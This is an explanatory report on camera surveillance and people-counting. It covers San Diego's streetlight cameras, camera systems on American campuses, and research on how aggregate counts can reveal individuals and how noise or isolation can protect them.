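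The City Attorney's Office argued that nobody had hidden that police might use the footage. The 2016 ordinance mentioned public safety, and the contract's price list included a service for access to photos and video. However, most residents learned only from news reports in 2019 that the streetlights were filming them, according to Marx's *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of "Sustainability"*. Both accounts can be true. The police didn't need to add a camera or alter the software that measured traffic, because the city's original purchase included the ability to retrieve video.

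Police also used the video in a wide range of cases. Under police procedure, officers were to consider the severity of a crime before viewing video, and a police lieutenant told the council in 2019 that they typically viewed it after violent crimes. Of the first 246 cases, 44 involved homicide or attempted homicide and 79 involved traffic collisions, but 11 involved vandalism and one involved illegal dumping. Voice of San Diego (2020) found from police records that investigators used the system at least 35 times during five days of protests against racism in May and June 2020, mostly to look into vandalism, looting and thrown objects.

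### Turning the cameras off

Voice of San Diego said the footage was on servers outside the city. The City Attorney's Office and the police, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2019), said it stayed on the streetlights until someone retrieved it, and events after the shutdown support their account.

In the summer of 2020, the council cut the programme's funding and the mayor ordered staff to turn the network off. Staff couldn't cut the power because the cameras shared a supply with the lamps. Ubicquia, a Florida company that had taken over the technology, offered to write code for a software switch and explained that "the units were not designed for this originally". The city eventually disconnected the units from the internet, but the cameras kept filming.

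That October, police in neighbouring El Cajon obtained a search warrant for the video in a murder investigation. Two days before the cameras would have erased it, San Diego took several units down and handed them over, according to Voice of San Diego. Nobody could reach the recordings through the network any more, but a court could still order the city to surrender the devices.

San Diego could have prevented this with one setting. In November 2019, the City Attorney's Office had told the mayor and council that they could reduce the storage time to zero. The units would then have kept no video but still sent their coded records, as the same hardware already did in Portland, Oregon. El Cajon's detectives would have had nothing to collect, but the recordings that helped solve murders would not have existed either. A later council could also have changed the setting back.

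San Diego returned to streetlight cameras in 2023, when the council approved 500 of them with number-plate readers, this time explicitly for the police. Balc (2026) reports in *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* that on November 16, 2026, the council voted 7–0 to stop using the plate readers and 5–2 to reject the policy governing the cameras. Four days after the vote, Flock Safety, which supplied the plate readers, confirmed that it had disconnected its services.

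### Three American campuses

A product specification lists what a camera can do, but not which functions are switched on or how staff use them. Reports about campus cameras often don't distinguish between these. The universities in the table bought their systems for security, not counting, but the equipment includes many of the same functions. The table draws on student journalism republished by Times of San Diego, The State News' *After shooting, MSU promised safety. It delivered surveillance*, The Tech's *Amid security concerns, MIT to spend over $3 million* and MIT's *Campus Security Cameras*.

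| University | What the equipment can do | What the university has switched on | What staff do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego State, over 1,300 cameras | The maker advertises face recognition, behaviour analysis and crowd measurement | Motion alerts in restricted areas after hours, and fault detection, according to campus police | Police deny any tracking, profiling or face recognition |
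| Michigan State, over 2,000 cameras in 2024 | Follow people and vehicles, count crowds, read number plates | Tracking software, since February 2024, on an unclear share of the campus | Staff watch the campus around the clock |
| MIT, over 500 new cameras | Detect faces, crowds and loitering; sort people by age, gender and clothing colour | No AI analysis, face recognition or sound, according to the university | Campus police have used video to identify suspects |

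At San Diego State, the evidence about the cameras' settings comes from the campus police, whose spokesperson told student reporters that the university limits the AI features out of respect for privacy. But The Daily Aztec found in a proposal from the manufacturer that the university's list of "desired capabilities" when it bought the system began with detecting unusual events or behaviour. There is no evidence that anyone has used the cameras this way, but students can't check for themselves. The residents' handbook mentions the cameras, over 330 of which are in residence halls, but not their AI functions.

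Michigan State has the clearest safety reason. In February 2023, a gunman killed three students there and critically injured five others. Consultants who reviewed the response recommended using AI to monitor the cameras, according to Bridge Michigan. The university was already planning a security centre, from which staff can now see the campus and lock doors remotely. Its police chief calls the centre "an unbelievable force multiplier" in EdTech Magazine (2026), which reports close to 3,000 cameras.

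Conor Healy, who studies the surveillance industry, read the contracts and told The State News that he saw nothing in them that would stop a shooting. Odis Johnson, who researches school shootings at Johns Hopkins University, thought that more cameras could at best help track a gunman. That would still help police know which building to enter during an attack. But attacks are rare, and staff watch the screens every day. Once, they reported people climbing onto a roof, and two officers went to the scene. The State News (2025) writes that the university presented this as a good use of the centre, while surveillance experts saw it as a warning.

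MIT said it installed its new cameras because theft, vandalism and property damage had exposed gaps in coverage. After The Tech reported on the cameras' AI functions in April 2026, the university asked a group of staff and students whether it should use any of those functions. In October, professors protested by decorating cameras with rhinestones and googly eyes (Metcalf, 2026, *MIT professors bedazzle cameras to protest expanding surveillance network*). MIT then announced that it had stopped exploring AI for the cameras and had no plans to resume, citing the complexity of the issue and growing concern about the pace of AI development.

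MIT's decision applies only to the cameras' settings. The cameras remain on the walls, so a future administration could reconsider. Leiden removed the capability, so anyone who wanted to track people there would have to buy new equipment and argue for it in public.

### Do the cameras discourage protest?

A camera can be used against a demonstration without recognising anyone. A Michigan State police official told The State News that the software could alert staff if people started to gather. Asked whether police would use this to monitor demonstrations, he answered "not that I can foresee". Student activists distrusted this answer, partly because campus police had sent undercover officers to a student club in 2001 and to protests in 2018.

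Such an alert requires only a count, so keeping the video on the camera wouldn't prevent it. But investigators in San Diego needed the video to look for individuals after protests, so storing none would have prevented that search.

Law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson told The State News that students might stay away from protests because the university could later use the recordings against them. His prediction is plausible, but none of these campuses has measured whether attendance changed. Students at Leiden protested against the cameras while the cameras were still running, so not everyone was deterred, but nobody can count the students who may have stayed at home.

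In March 2026, the University of Michigan Faculty Senate (2026) called on the university, which had installed at least 1,200 new cameras, to study whether they cause unease and constrain free expression. It also asked for a study of how well cameras help deter and solve violent crime, saying that existing research on their usefulness is out of date.

Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, has proposed a test of whether people accept being watched. They must say that they accept it, their reason must be that they have benefited or suffered no harm, and they must not have changed their routes, what they look up, what they say or whether they attend assemblies. Someone who agrees only because the cameras are unavoidable doesn't pass. In an earlier experiment, Fujii put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified all 2,218 households in the area. Residents gave positive opinions,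 which aren't enough to pass his test, and Zorz (2026) notes in *Who watches the AI watching your street?* that the experiment didn't measure their behaviour.

### Settings that outsiders can check

Bart Jacobs, a professor of computer security and privacy at Radboud University, told Mare that a university may lawfully buy equipment with more functions than it uses. He thought a university that does so has a moral duty to commission regular independent audits and to make clear who may change the privacy settings and when.

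Publishing the settings would be an easy first step. If Leiden had done this, the public would have known each camera's privacy level, who held the master key and when anyone had last used it. People could easily have checked the university's claim about "only numbers" against level 1. Publication doesn't prove that the stated settings are accurate, but it gives staff, students and journalists a specific claim to test. San Diego's police kept a public log of the cases in which they had viewed video, which allowed reporters to count the requests made during the protests.

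An auditor can then test whether the camera follows its published settings by logging in with each type of account, trying to open a live view, and recording everything the camera sends for a few days. Leiden's security test did none of this. Remote attestation could provide checks between audits.

Fujii's proposal, described by Zorz, concerns streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously. Each city would run its AI systems behind a firewall controlled by an independent body, the Recorder. It would work as follows:

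1. Before releasing any result, the operator declares which cameras and period it covers and what it is for.
2. The Recorder checks the declaration against the legal rules and enters its decision in a tamper-resistant record. It can't read the result itself.
3. Auditors arrive unannounced and compare some of the declarations with what the operator actually released.
4. An operator who has lied faces fines, prosecution or public exposure.

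The unannounced audits are essential because the Recorder can't detect a lie. An operator could say that it needed video to find a missing child and then use it to follow somebody else. Fujii sets no minimum number of audits. He asks only that the expected cost of misuse exceed its expected benefit, which can be written as:

p × S > B

Here p is the chance of being caught, S is the cost of the penalty to the operator and B is the benefit of the misuse. If auditors check 2% of releases and always recognise a false declaration, the penalty must cost the operator more than 50 times the benefit. Such a penalty may deter a company that sells data, but it is harder to apply to a public body, which may pay a fine with taxpayers' money and whose staff may believe they are preventing a crime.

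The scheme would probably not have stopped San Diego's police. Their rules allowed them to view the video, so they could have declared their purpose truthfully and received permission. But the scheme would have created a complete record of their requests, including those made during the protests. The handover of the units to El Cajon would have bypassed the firewall. Fujii also accepts that operators might gain influence over the Recorder, and that the system would enforce even unfair rules.

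People-counting cameras are easier to supervise than the street cameras Fujii discusses. Fujii's Recorder can't inspect the street cameras' results because they may describe people. But a counter's messages should contain only a time, a direction and a number, so an independent body could safely read every one.

### Counting without a camera

The strongest protection against misuse of video is to count people with a sensor that doesn't record it. Leiden's council was willing to discuss such alternatives. The university had tried infrared scanners and estimates based on Wi-Fi signals or carbon dioxide, but its spokesperson told Mare they were "insufficiently reliable". She gave no error rates in that statement, so it is hard to judge how much worse they were than the cameras.

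An infrared beam counter can't identify people, but it may count two people walking side by side as one. Sutjarittham's beam counters had an average error of 13%, or about ten people in a class of 75. An error that size could easily hide a breach of a legal limit, but it would rarely affect a decision about whether the class needs a 300-seat hall.

A carbon dioxide sensor detects the gas that people breathe out. The level takes time to rise after a class arrives and to fall after it leaves, and an open window changes it too. The sensor is therefore poorly suited to counting people through a door, but it may be enough to tell whether a room is in use and needs heating. Like a beam, it cannot recognise someone who comes back.

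Wi-Fi sensors count devices, so they miss people who aren't carrying one and may count someone with a phone and a laptop twice. Because phones now randomise their addresses, one phone can also be counted as several.

Sensors other than cameras can also track people. Lidar, for example, measures distances with laser pulses and builds up a moving outline of each person. It records no faces or colours, but it can follow individuals much as a depth camera does. Its picture is often coarser, so the ICPR competition's results for depth images don't carry over to it. An operator who chooses lidar for privacy should still delete the tracks after each crossing.

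The error of any of these sensors depends on the door's width, how people move through it and how crowded it gets. An operator can measure the error by having someone count by hand at a few doors for several days, including the busiest hours, and comparing those counts with the sensor's. Leiden's staff already knew how to do this because they had checked room use by hand at the start of each semester.

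Covid limits may have justified Leiden's demand for accuracy, but less accurate counts are enough for planning cleaning, opening hours and room use. If the department had reconsidered the equipment each time it added a purpose, it might have found that a beam across the door was good enough.

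## Can totals reveal individuals?

An infrared beam produces only totals, and a well-designed counting camera sends only totals. The privacy case for both devices rests on totals revealing little or nothing about any one person. How much a total reveals depends on how many people it covers, how often a new one appears, and what the person reading it already knows.

### One office and one desk

Suppose a counter hangs above the door of one lecturer's office. On Tuesday it records one person going in at 08:52, one out at 12:31, one in at 13:15 and one out at 16:40. Her name is on the door, so her head of department can work out that she spent seven hours and four minutes in her office and took a 44-minute lunch. A visitor or a cleaner could have caused any of those crossings, but a month of similar Tuesdays would leave little doubt about her hours.

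Totals of zero are informative too. A fortnight of them suggests that the lecturer is away, and at the door of a one-person flat they would show a burglar when to break in. *Absence Privacy Loss* (Saini and Saddik, 2015) raises the concern that someone could use sensors to establish that a person is absent from one place and predict where else they are.

Operators often hide small counts as a precaution, for example by publishing nothing below ten. This protects the lecturer only if they hide zeros in the same way. If the system displays "fewer than ten" when one to nine people are present and "0" when nobody is, the label shows that she is in.

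Hiding small counts doesn't prevent subtraction. Suppose a camera in a library counts people in two zones. Zone A is the whole reading room, and zone B is the same room without the desk by the window. At three o'clock there are 12 people in A and 11 in B. Both counts are above the limit, so the operator publishes both, and anyone can calculate how many people are at the desk:

|A| − |B| = 12 − 11 = 1

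If zone B lies entirely inside zone A, subtracting B's count from A's gives the number of people in the part of A outside B. If the difference is one and the same student always sits in that part, a reader who knows this can tell that she is there. If each zone included some floor that the other didn't, a difference of one could also mean that three people were in the part covered only by A and two in the part covered only by B.

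Operators can easily publish such a pair by accident. A university might report 43 people on a floor and 15, 14 and 13 in three of its four rooms, and hide the figure for the fourth because it is too small. The three published counts add up to 42, so the fourth room has one person in it. Running totals, like those Axis cameras send, allow the same subtraction over time. Someone who sees a total of 212 at 14:00 and 213 at 14:01 knows that one person crossed in that minute.

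To prevent this, the operator has to check what people can calculate from all the published figures together. On the four-room floor, it could withhold the floor total or hide a second room's count. Counting errors offer some protection, since a difference of one may be a mistake, but the operator cannot rely on an error occurring when it is needed.

### Why minute-by-minute totals reveal more

A daily total for the lecturer's door would be two entries and two exits, which shows that someone came but not when. Minute-by-minute totals would show when she arrived, went to lunch and left. Shorter periods also cover fewer people. If 480 people each pass through a door once in eight hours, the average is one person a minute.

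The risk to an individual grows with the number of published counts that include them, because each count is further evidence about them. Liu, Shilov and colleagues (2024) make this point about location totals in general in *Sub-Optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks*.

Frequent totals can expose people even in rooms that several people use. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy-Enhanced Architecture for Occupancy-based HVAC Control*, give an example from buildings that adjust their heating to the number of people in each room. One of two people leaves a room, and the count in a private office goes up by one. The totals don't show which of them moved, but it was probably the office's owner, whose name is in the building's directory. Jia and colleagues add that the person who exploits the counts may be an insider.

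Wang and Tague automated the same reasoning in *Non-Invasive User Tracking via Passive Sensing*, using records of four people in an office building with 14 rooms. Their software learned from nine days of records how likely each person was to go from any room to any other. Between 52% and 71% of each person's moves began or ended at their own office, which made their habits easy to tell apart. For a tenth day, the software received only the number of people in each room and searched for the four paths that best explained the changes in those numbers.

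With a new count every second, the method placed people in the right room about 96% of the time. With one every 128 seconds, it was right less than 20% of the time at the moments when a count changed. Accuracy also fell with more people, to about 61% in a simulation with 20 people and a count every second.

This experiment comes close to a building with a counter in every room, but the counts were unrealistically accurate. Wang and Tague calculated them from a log of where each person had been, so no one was missed or counted twice.

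### Finding out whether someone is in the data

Membership inference means working out from published statistics whether a particular person's data is included in them. Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, were the first to study it for location totals. They set it up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a target.
2. An organiser picks a group of other people at random and tosses a coin. On heads, the target joins the group. On tails, another random person does.
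3. The organiser releases the number of group members at each place in each hour.
4. The attacker guesses whether the target is in the group.

To make the guess, the attacker trains software on practice groups, half of which include the target. The software then gives each new set of totals a score for how likely it is to include them. Pyrgelis and colleagues measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of true members that the attacker catches against the share of non-members wrongly identified, as the attacker accepts lower and lower scores. The area under it equals a probability:

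AUC = P(score of a random set with the target > score of a random set without)

A value of 0.83 means that the set that includes the target scores higher than the set that doesn't 83% of the time, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

The researchers used two sets of real journeys. One recorded where the 10,000 busiest travel cards on London's public transport touched in and out over four weeks in 2010. The other recorded the positions of 534 San Francisco taxis over three weeks, on a grid of 100 squares. The table gives the average AUC over 150 targets in each city for the best single type of software.

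| What the attacker knows | London travellers | San Francisco taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Where some people, including the target, were that week | 0.99 in groups of 10; 0.83 in groups of 100; near 0.5 in groups of 1,000 | 0.90 in groups of 10; 0.68 in groups of 100 |
| Earlier totals for the same groups, and which groups included the target | 0.99 in groups of 1,000 and of 9,500 | 0.57 in groups of 500 |
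| Earlier totals for different groups, and which groups included the target | 0.78 in groups of 100; near 0.5 in groups of 1,000 | 0.71 in groups of 5; near 0.5 in groups of several hundred |

Small groups offer little protection because one person makes up a large part of their totals. Routine also matters, as commuters were easier to find than taxis, whose routes depend on their passengers. In groups of 1,000 commuters whose earlier totals the attacker knew, a single Monday's totals gave an AUC of 0.97 and a Saturday's gave 0.80. Releasing only eight hours of Monday's totals lowered the AUC to 0.91.

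For groups of 9,500, the attack's AUC reached as high as 1.0, but the attack may not have detected the target's own journeys. The attacker had three weeks of totals for 150 groups, knew which of them included the target, and then had to classify the same 150 groups in the fourth week. Software could do this by recognising each group's usual pattern. When the groups changed, the attack on 1,000 commuters did no better on average than guessing.

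Real attackers are also unlikely to have such knowledge. According to Guan, Guépin and colleagues (2024), in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, an attacker would need hundreds of past totals labelled by whether they include the target, which nobody has reason to release. Their own attack needs only the published totals, the positions of the places they cover, and some of the target's visits, which an attacker might learn from social media.

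The software uses the totals to estimate how popular each place and hour is and how many visits people make on average. It then simulates 5,000 people with plausible movements, puts them into practice groups, and adds the target to half of the groups. When the attacker knew all of the target's visits, the AUC was 0.99 for groups of 1,000 people drawn from the phone records of about 11,000 residents of a Latin American city.

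This is far better than the first attack on London travellers did with groups of the same size. The level of detail probably explains much of the difference. Pyrgelis and colleagues reduced each station's week to seven summary statistics, while Guan and colleagues used every hourly count from about 500 phone masts over a month, or about 360,000 numbers. With so much detail, a single zero can rule the target out of the group, for example if the target was near a certain mast at three in the morning and the total there was zero.

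Hiding small counts weakened the attack only gradually. When counts of one were hidden, the AUC was still above 0.97. Hiding every count up to five lowered it to below 0.55, but also removed 99% of the non-zero counts and left the data nearly useless. Partial knowledge of the target's visits was often enough. Even with some random noise added and counts of one hidden, an attacker who knew a tenth of the visits reached an AUC of 0.84.

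All of these scores come from games in which half the groups include the target. Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, object that real attackers seldom start with such good odds. In their example, an attack catches every member and wrongly identifies 5% of non-members. If 1,000 out of 2,000 people are members, about 95% of the people it identifies are members. If only 20 are members, it identifies those 20 and 99 others, so it is right 17% of the time. Running such an attack on a university's whole student list will therefore identify mostly the wrong people, though it may give fairly reliable confirmation to someone who already has good reason to suspect one student.

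An attacker usually learns nothing by confirming that someone is in an ordinary doorway counter's total. The total includes everyone who walks through, so an attacker who knows that a woman came in at 9:14 already knows that she was counted. Being in the total becomes sensitive when everyone in it has something else in common. Pyrgelis and colleagues give the example of statistics on the movements of Alzheimer's patients, where being in the data means having the disease. A camera operator could create a similar problem by publishing how many people went from a clinic to each of the surrounding streets, although a plain doorway counter can't produce those figures.

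### Rebuilding paths from totals

Membership inference starts with a known target. In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, Xu, Tu and colleagues (2017) tried to reconstruct everyone's movements without any prior knowledge of them, using the number of phone users near each mast in every half hour. If the first total of the day is 40 people near a mast, the attack starts 40 anonymous paths there, then extends each path half hour by half hour.

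From midnight to six, it predicts that people will stay where they are. During the day, it predicts that they will keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction:

predicted position = current position + (current position − previous position)

The next totals show how many people were near each mast. The attack assigns each path to one of these places so as to minimise the total distance between predicted and assigned positions. Suppose two paths have predicted positions at kilometres 0 and 3 of a road, and the next totals show one person at kilometre 1 and one at kilometre 3. Assigning the first path to kilometre 1 and the second to kilometre 3 gives a total distance of 1 + 0 = 1 km. The reverse gives 3 + 2 = 5 km, so the attack uses the first assignment. For thousands of paths, it finds the combination with the smallest total distance using the Hungarian algorithm, as camera trackers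 do.

This produces a separate set of paths for each day. To join them, the attack looks for people with the same routine:

G = H(both days together) − [H(day 1) + H(day 2)] / 2

H is entropy, a measure of how widely a path's time is spread over different places. G is 0 if two paths visit the same places in the same proportions, because combining them doesn't change the entropy, and close to 1 if they have no places in common. The attack pairs each path from one day with a path from the next so that the total of the G values is as small as possible.

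Individual paths rebuilt from totals were correct for 91% of half-hour periods in an app's data on 15,500 people, and for 73% in a phone network's data on 100,000. The paths had no names attached, but the two most visited places on each path, usually home and work, were enough to single out over 95% of the paths.

The attack's accuracy rose from 73% to 82% when Xu and colleagues replaced the phone network's half-hourly totals with three-hourly ones. In Wang and Tague's office, by contrast, a gap of about two minutes defeated the software. This is probably because office workers make short trips down the corridor, which a two-minute gap can miss, while phone users often stay near one mast for hours. An operator therefore can't choose a safe interval without knowing how long people usually stay in one place.

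### Why the replication did worse

Francis and Wagner doubt that the attack recovered much beyond people's homes and workplaces, though they couldn't get the data to check. If someone spends ten hours a day at home and eight at work, a path that gets only those two places right is 75% correct. Xu and colleagues report that the app's users spent 76% of their time near a single mast, which supports the objection for that dataset. In the phone network's data, only 36% of records came from each person's main mast, so staying in one place explains less of the attack's accuracy there.

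The way the researchers filled gaps in the data may also have helped the attack. When a phone had no record for a half hour, they estimated its position by assuming steady movement between the records before and after. The app averaged 496 records per person over 672 half hours, so at least a quarter of the positions were presumably estimates. The attack also predicts steady movement during the day, which makes the estimated positions easier to recover than real ones.

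In *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024) rewrote the attack and tested it on public data, because the original data belonged to companies. For groups of about 40 people in Beijing, the original method was right at most 41% of the time. Their improved version took account of common routes and compared each new day with the previous three instead of one. It reached 54% accuracy in Beijing, and 32% for 197 taxis in Porto.

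Part of the gap comes from the public data. To obtain complete records for a fixed group, D'Silva and colleagues had to move journeys from different dates to a common start date and assume that people stayed still when data were missing. The attack also assumes that people rest at night, but about 18% of the trips in the full Porto taxi collection began between midnight and 6 a.m. However, the researchers also concluded that the original data suited the attack exceptionally well and that accuracies above 90% may greatly overestimate its success in practice.

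They suspect that their small groups lowered the scores. Xu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, because their attack was 99% accurate with 1,000 people and only about 50% accurate with 100,000. The 50% figure is also hard to reconcile with the 73% they report for the same phone network's data. A cautious reading is that totals can leak parts of people's paths, but that attacks can't be expected to get 90% of the points right.

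An attacker also couldn't tell which points in a rebuilt path are correct, even if half of them are. Both teams calculated accuracy by comparing each rebuilt path with a real one, which an attacker wouldn't have.

### From phone masts to cameras

The recovery attack works only if the totals cover the same people in every period. D'Silva and colleagues specify that each period's totals must add up to the whole group, with no missing people or records. A street counter falls far short of this, because most of the people in view at 10:05 have gone by 10:06, and many won't come back that day.

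A dormitory comes much closer to the conditions the attack needs. Suppose 120 students live in one, with counters covering every room, corridor and exit. If there are no visitors, the counts plus the number of residents who are out add up to 120. The residents sleep in the same place every night and have regular timetables. An office floor with assigned rooms is similar, and its directory supplies the names. In either building, though, a curious administrator may not need the attack. If the operator publishes a count for every single bedroom, most of the paths are visible without reconstruction.

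In all of these experiments, the researchers attacked totals they had calculated themselves from data about individuals, not totals from real cameras. Pyrgelis and colleagues used travel card records and taxi positions, Guan and colleagues used phone records and tweets, and both studies of path recovery used records of individual phones, people or vehicles.

Those totals had no errors, but real cameras make mistakes, such as missing people hidden behind others. If a dormitory's counters miss one resident, the totals add up to 119 instead of 120, and the attack has one path it can't match to a location. Wang and Tague's model can in principle allow for counting errors, but they tested it only with perfect counts. Errors probably make paths harder to recover, but how much harder is unknown.

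Testing whether camera totals reveal people's movements would require an independent record of where everyone had been, which a well-designed counter never creates. A university could ask volunteers on one office floor to carry location tags for a week, then try to rebuild their movements from the cameras' totals and check the result against the tags. The one-person office and the window desk don't need such a test, because the risk there follows from simple arithmetic.

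### What totals reveal about groups

Totals can harm people even when nobody can pick out an individual. Suppose a counter on a street beside a mosque usually records 40 people between one and two in the afternoon, but 380 on Fridays. The difference is a rough estimate of the congregation's size. If the Friday figure drops to 150 after a police raid, anyone who wanted to frighten worshippers away can see that the raid worked. All of these counts are large, so a rule against publishing small ones wouldn't hide any of them.

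Live totals for a city square can show police and a protest's opponents when a crowd starts to form and how quickly it grows. The same totals can help staff prevent a crush, and organisers may want them published if officials understate the turnout. The harm depends on who acts on the totals, as with the alert for gatherings that a police official described at Michigan State.

A large total can also reveal what every member of a group did, without anyone being followed, if the reader knows who belongs to the group. If a union invites 30 employees to a meeting and the counter shows 30 people in the room, a manager with the invitation list can conclude that all of them came, provided nobody else attended. If nobody enters an office building on the day of a strike, the manager knows that all 200 of its employees stayed away.

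Francis and Wagner argue that drawing a conclusion about someone from statistics on their group shouldn't automatically count as a breach of anonymity. They start from the principle that data can't violate the privacy of someone it doesn't include, so an attack is a problem only if it reveals more about people in the data than about similar people outside it. By that standard, the Friday total doesn't breach the worshippers' anonymity, because it reveals just as much about a member of the congregation who was ill at home.

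Checking whether a total hides each person's attendance is a sensible test of anonymity, but it doesn't account for harm to a group. Suppose a camera counts 380 people at a mosque one Friday, and the police decide to watch the mosque because of that total. They will also watch a man who was ill that day when he returns the following week. Adding enough noise to hide one person wouldn't protect him, because the published total would still be close to 380.

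The operator can better protect people who attend a mosque by limiting who sees the figures and how soon. Monthly averages that arrive weeks later and don't separate Fridays from other days are enough for someone planning a wider pavement. They are little use to someone who wants to send officers to the mosque and needs to know how many people are there that afternoon.

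## Can counts be made safe by noise or encryption?

The attacks on totals work best when the totals are exact. In the library with the window desk, subtracting 11 people from 12 showed that one person was at the desk. If the operator had published 13 and 10, the difference would have been three, and nobody could have told whether the student was there. Operators can deliberately add random errors like these. Encryption addresses a separate problem by letting a server calculate how many people walked from one camera to another without reading any individual's record.

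### How much noise hides one person

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that published results barely depend on whether any one person's data was used. Suppose D is an hour of data from a library door, and D′ is the same data without one woman's visit. A publishing method M is ε-differentially private if the following holds for every such pair, in both directions, and for every set of possible results S:

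Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values give stronger protection. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the woman's visit as without it. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that she came, seeing the published total can't make them more than 73% sure. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%.

The usual method is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its spread depends on a scale, b:

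b = Δ / ε

Δ is the sensitivity, the most one person can change the result. For a simple count it is 1, as *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) notes, so at ε = 1 the scale is also 1. Suppose 212 people came in, including the woman, and the system added noise of +1 and published 213. Without her, the true count would have been 211, and the same result would have needed noise of +2. At a scale of 1, noise of +1 is e times as likely as noise of +2, which is the largest ratio the definition allows.

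The chance that the noise is larger than t in either direction is e^(−t/b). This chance is 5% when t is about three times b, so when the scale b is 1, the published count is within about 3 of the true count in 95% of releases. The system can round the result or replace a negative count with zero without weakening the guarantee, because neither step uses the original data again.

Repeated releases weaken the privacy guarantee. If a web page adds fresh noise to the same hourly total each time it loads, an attacker can average the results of 100 loads, which reduces the typical error from 1.4 to 0.14 and reveals the exact count. The values of ε add up, so 100 releases at ε = 1 guarantee only ε = 100. An operator therefore has to publish each total only once, or set a limit on the sum of the ε values, called a privacy budget, and refuse further requests once that limit is reached.

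### One crossing or a whole day

Noise with a scale of 1 hides a single crossing. Someone who works in the library may go through the door 20 times a day, and hiding whether she came in at all that day means hiding all 20 crossings. Removing her could lower the day's hourly totals by a combined 20, so the sensitivity is 20 and the error in each count grows to about 60.

| What the noise hides, at ε = 1 | Error in 95% of releases | 400 people enter a hall | 12 people enter a seminar room |
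|---|---|---|---|
| One crossing | Up to about 3 | 397 to 403 | 9 to 15 |
| A day of up to 20 crossings | Up to about 60 | 340 to 460 | −48 to 72 |

The noise is the same size whether the room is large or small. An error of 60 may be tolerable when staff want to know whether a hall is nearly full, but it makes a seminar room's count meaningless. Even an error of 3 could make a room with 12 people appear to have 9.

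Repeated counts reveal habits even when noise hides each crossing. Suppose the lecturer from the previous section arrives at her office between 8:45 and 9:00 every Tuesday. On any one Tuesday, noise of up to 3 hides whether the count for those 15 minutes was one or zero. Averaging the counts over 20 Tuesdays reduces the typical error to about 0.3, so her head of department can see that somebody regularly arrives then.

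Pyrgelis and colleagues measured how much the stronger protection reduced accuracy on their London travel card data. One card could contribute up to 207 times to a week's hourly station totals. At ε = 1, noise that hid a single contribution made the totals wrong by about 30% on average. Their membership inference attack did better than guessing on exact totals, and this noise removed only 38% of that advantage. Noise that hid someone's whole week protected people well, but the average error was about 82 times the size of the totals. These totals covered groups of 9,500 people, and the researchers found the loss of accuracy prohibitive for small groups.

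Other methods need less noise for the same guarantee. One of those tested summarises each station's weekly rhythm in 25 numbers, adds noise to them, and rebuilds the hourly totals from the result. At ε = 1, with a person's whole week protected, the totals had an average error of 70% and the attacker's advantage fell by about 90%. At ε = 10 the totals were accurate to within 3%, but the advantage fell by only 45%, and by 20% when the attacker had trained on noisy totals instead of exact ones. A guarantee of ε = 10 is very weak, because a result can be up to 22,000 times as likely with someone's data as without it. Buyers therefore learn little from the words "differentially private" on a product sheet unless the vendor also states ε and whether the guarantee covers a crossing, a day or a longer period.

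### Why video is harder

The limit of 20 crossings is an assumption about how people behave. A transport company can enforce such a limit by ignoring every entry after a card's 20th, but a doorway counter can't tell someone's first crossing from their 21st unless it re-identifies them.

Even during a single visit, a tracker may count one person as several. *CityOS* (2026), a proposed privacy architecture for city sensors, reports a test of a current detector and the BoT-SORT tracker on four videos from fixed cameras. Only 56.5% of the people kept the same tracking number throughout. One in ten received four or more numbers, and the maximum was nine.

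The architecture can deal with this in two ways. The cautious way assumes that everything the camera detects in a period might be the same person. If the operator wants to count up to 100 people, the sensitivity is 100, and at ε = 1 the error can reach 300. The count may also fail if more than 100 people turn up. The other way relies on the tracker and sets the sensitivity to nine, which cuts the error to about 27. But nine is only the worst case in four videos. The tracker might give 12 numbers to someone who keeps disappearing behind market stalls. She would then have less protection than the operator had promised, and no one would notice.

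### Limiting time instead of recognising people

*Privid* (2021) describes a system that works without identifying which detections belong to the same person. It is for camera owners, such as a city, that want to let others analyse their video without seeing it. A transport department or a shop sends in its own software and gets back a statistic with noise added.

The camera owner sets two limits, ρ (rho) for the longest time a person stays in view and K for the number of times they appear. A woman who is visible for 30 seconds before entering a building and 10 seconds when leaving fits within ρ = 30 seconds and K = 2. The full guarantee covers anything that stays within the limits, including her rucksack and her way of walking, even if the software never detected her. Blurring, by contrast, protects only the people whom the software detects in every frame.

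The owner can estimate ρ with imperfect software. On ten minutes of campus video, a detector missed 29% of what it should have found, but tracking software estimated the longest stay at 83 seconds, close to the true figure of 81. On a busy street, the detector missed 76%, and the estimate was 354 seconds instead of 270. An overestimate is safe because it only adds noise. However, the test was small, with ten minutes of video from each of three places, and somebody may stay longer on another day.

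The system then works as follows:

1. It cuts the video into chunks, for example of five seconds each.
2. It runs the analyst's program on each chunk separately, with no network connection and no memory of other chunks.
3. Each run adds a limited number of rows to a table, such as one for each person who has just come into view.
4. The system calculates the requested statistic from the table, adds Laplace noise, and releases only the result.

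The isolation is necessary because the program may be malicious. It could be written to report ten people whenever it sees a certain red rucksack and nobody otherwise, so that the total reveals whether the owner of the rucksack was there. It could also run for longer when it sees the rucksack, so the system makes every run take the same time. *Privid* assumes the worst and calculates how many rows one person could influence:

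Δ = r × K × (1 + ⌈ρ / c⌉)

Here r is the maximum number of rows per chunk, c is the length of a chunk, and the brackets mean rounding up. The extra 1 allows for someone who first appears in the last frame of a chunk. For the woman at the building, with five-second chunks and up to ten rows in each, Δ is 10 × 2 × 7 = 140. At ε = 1 the published count could be wrong by 420. Most of that noise is needed because the program comes from a stranger. An operator who runs one trusted program on its own counter can set a much lower sensitivity.

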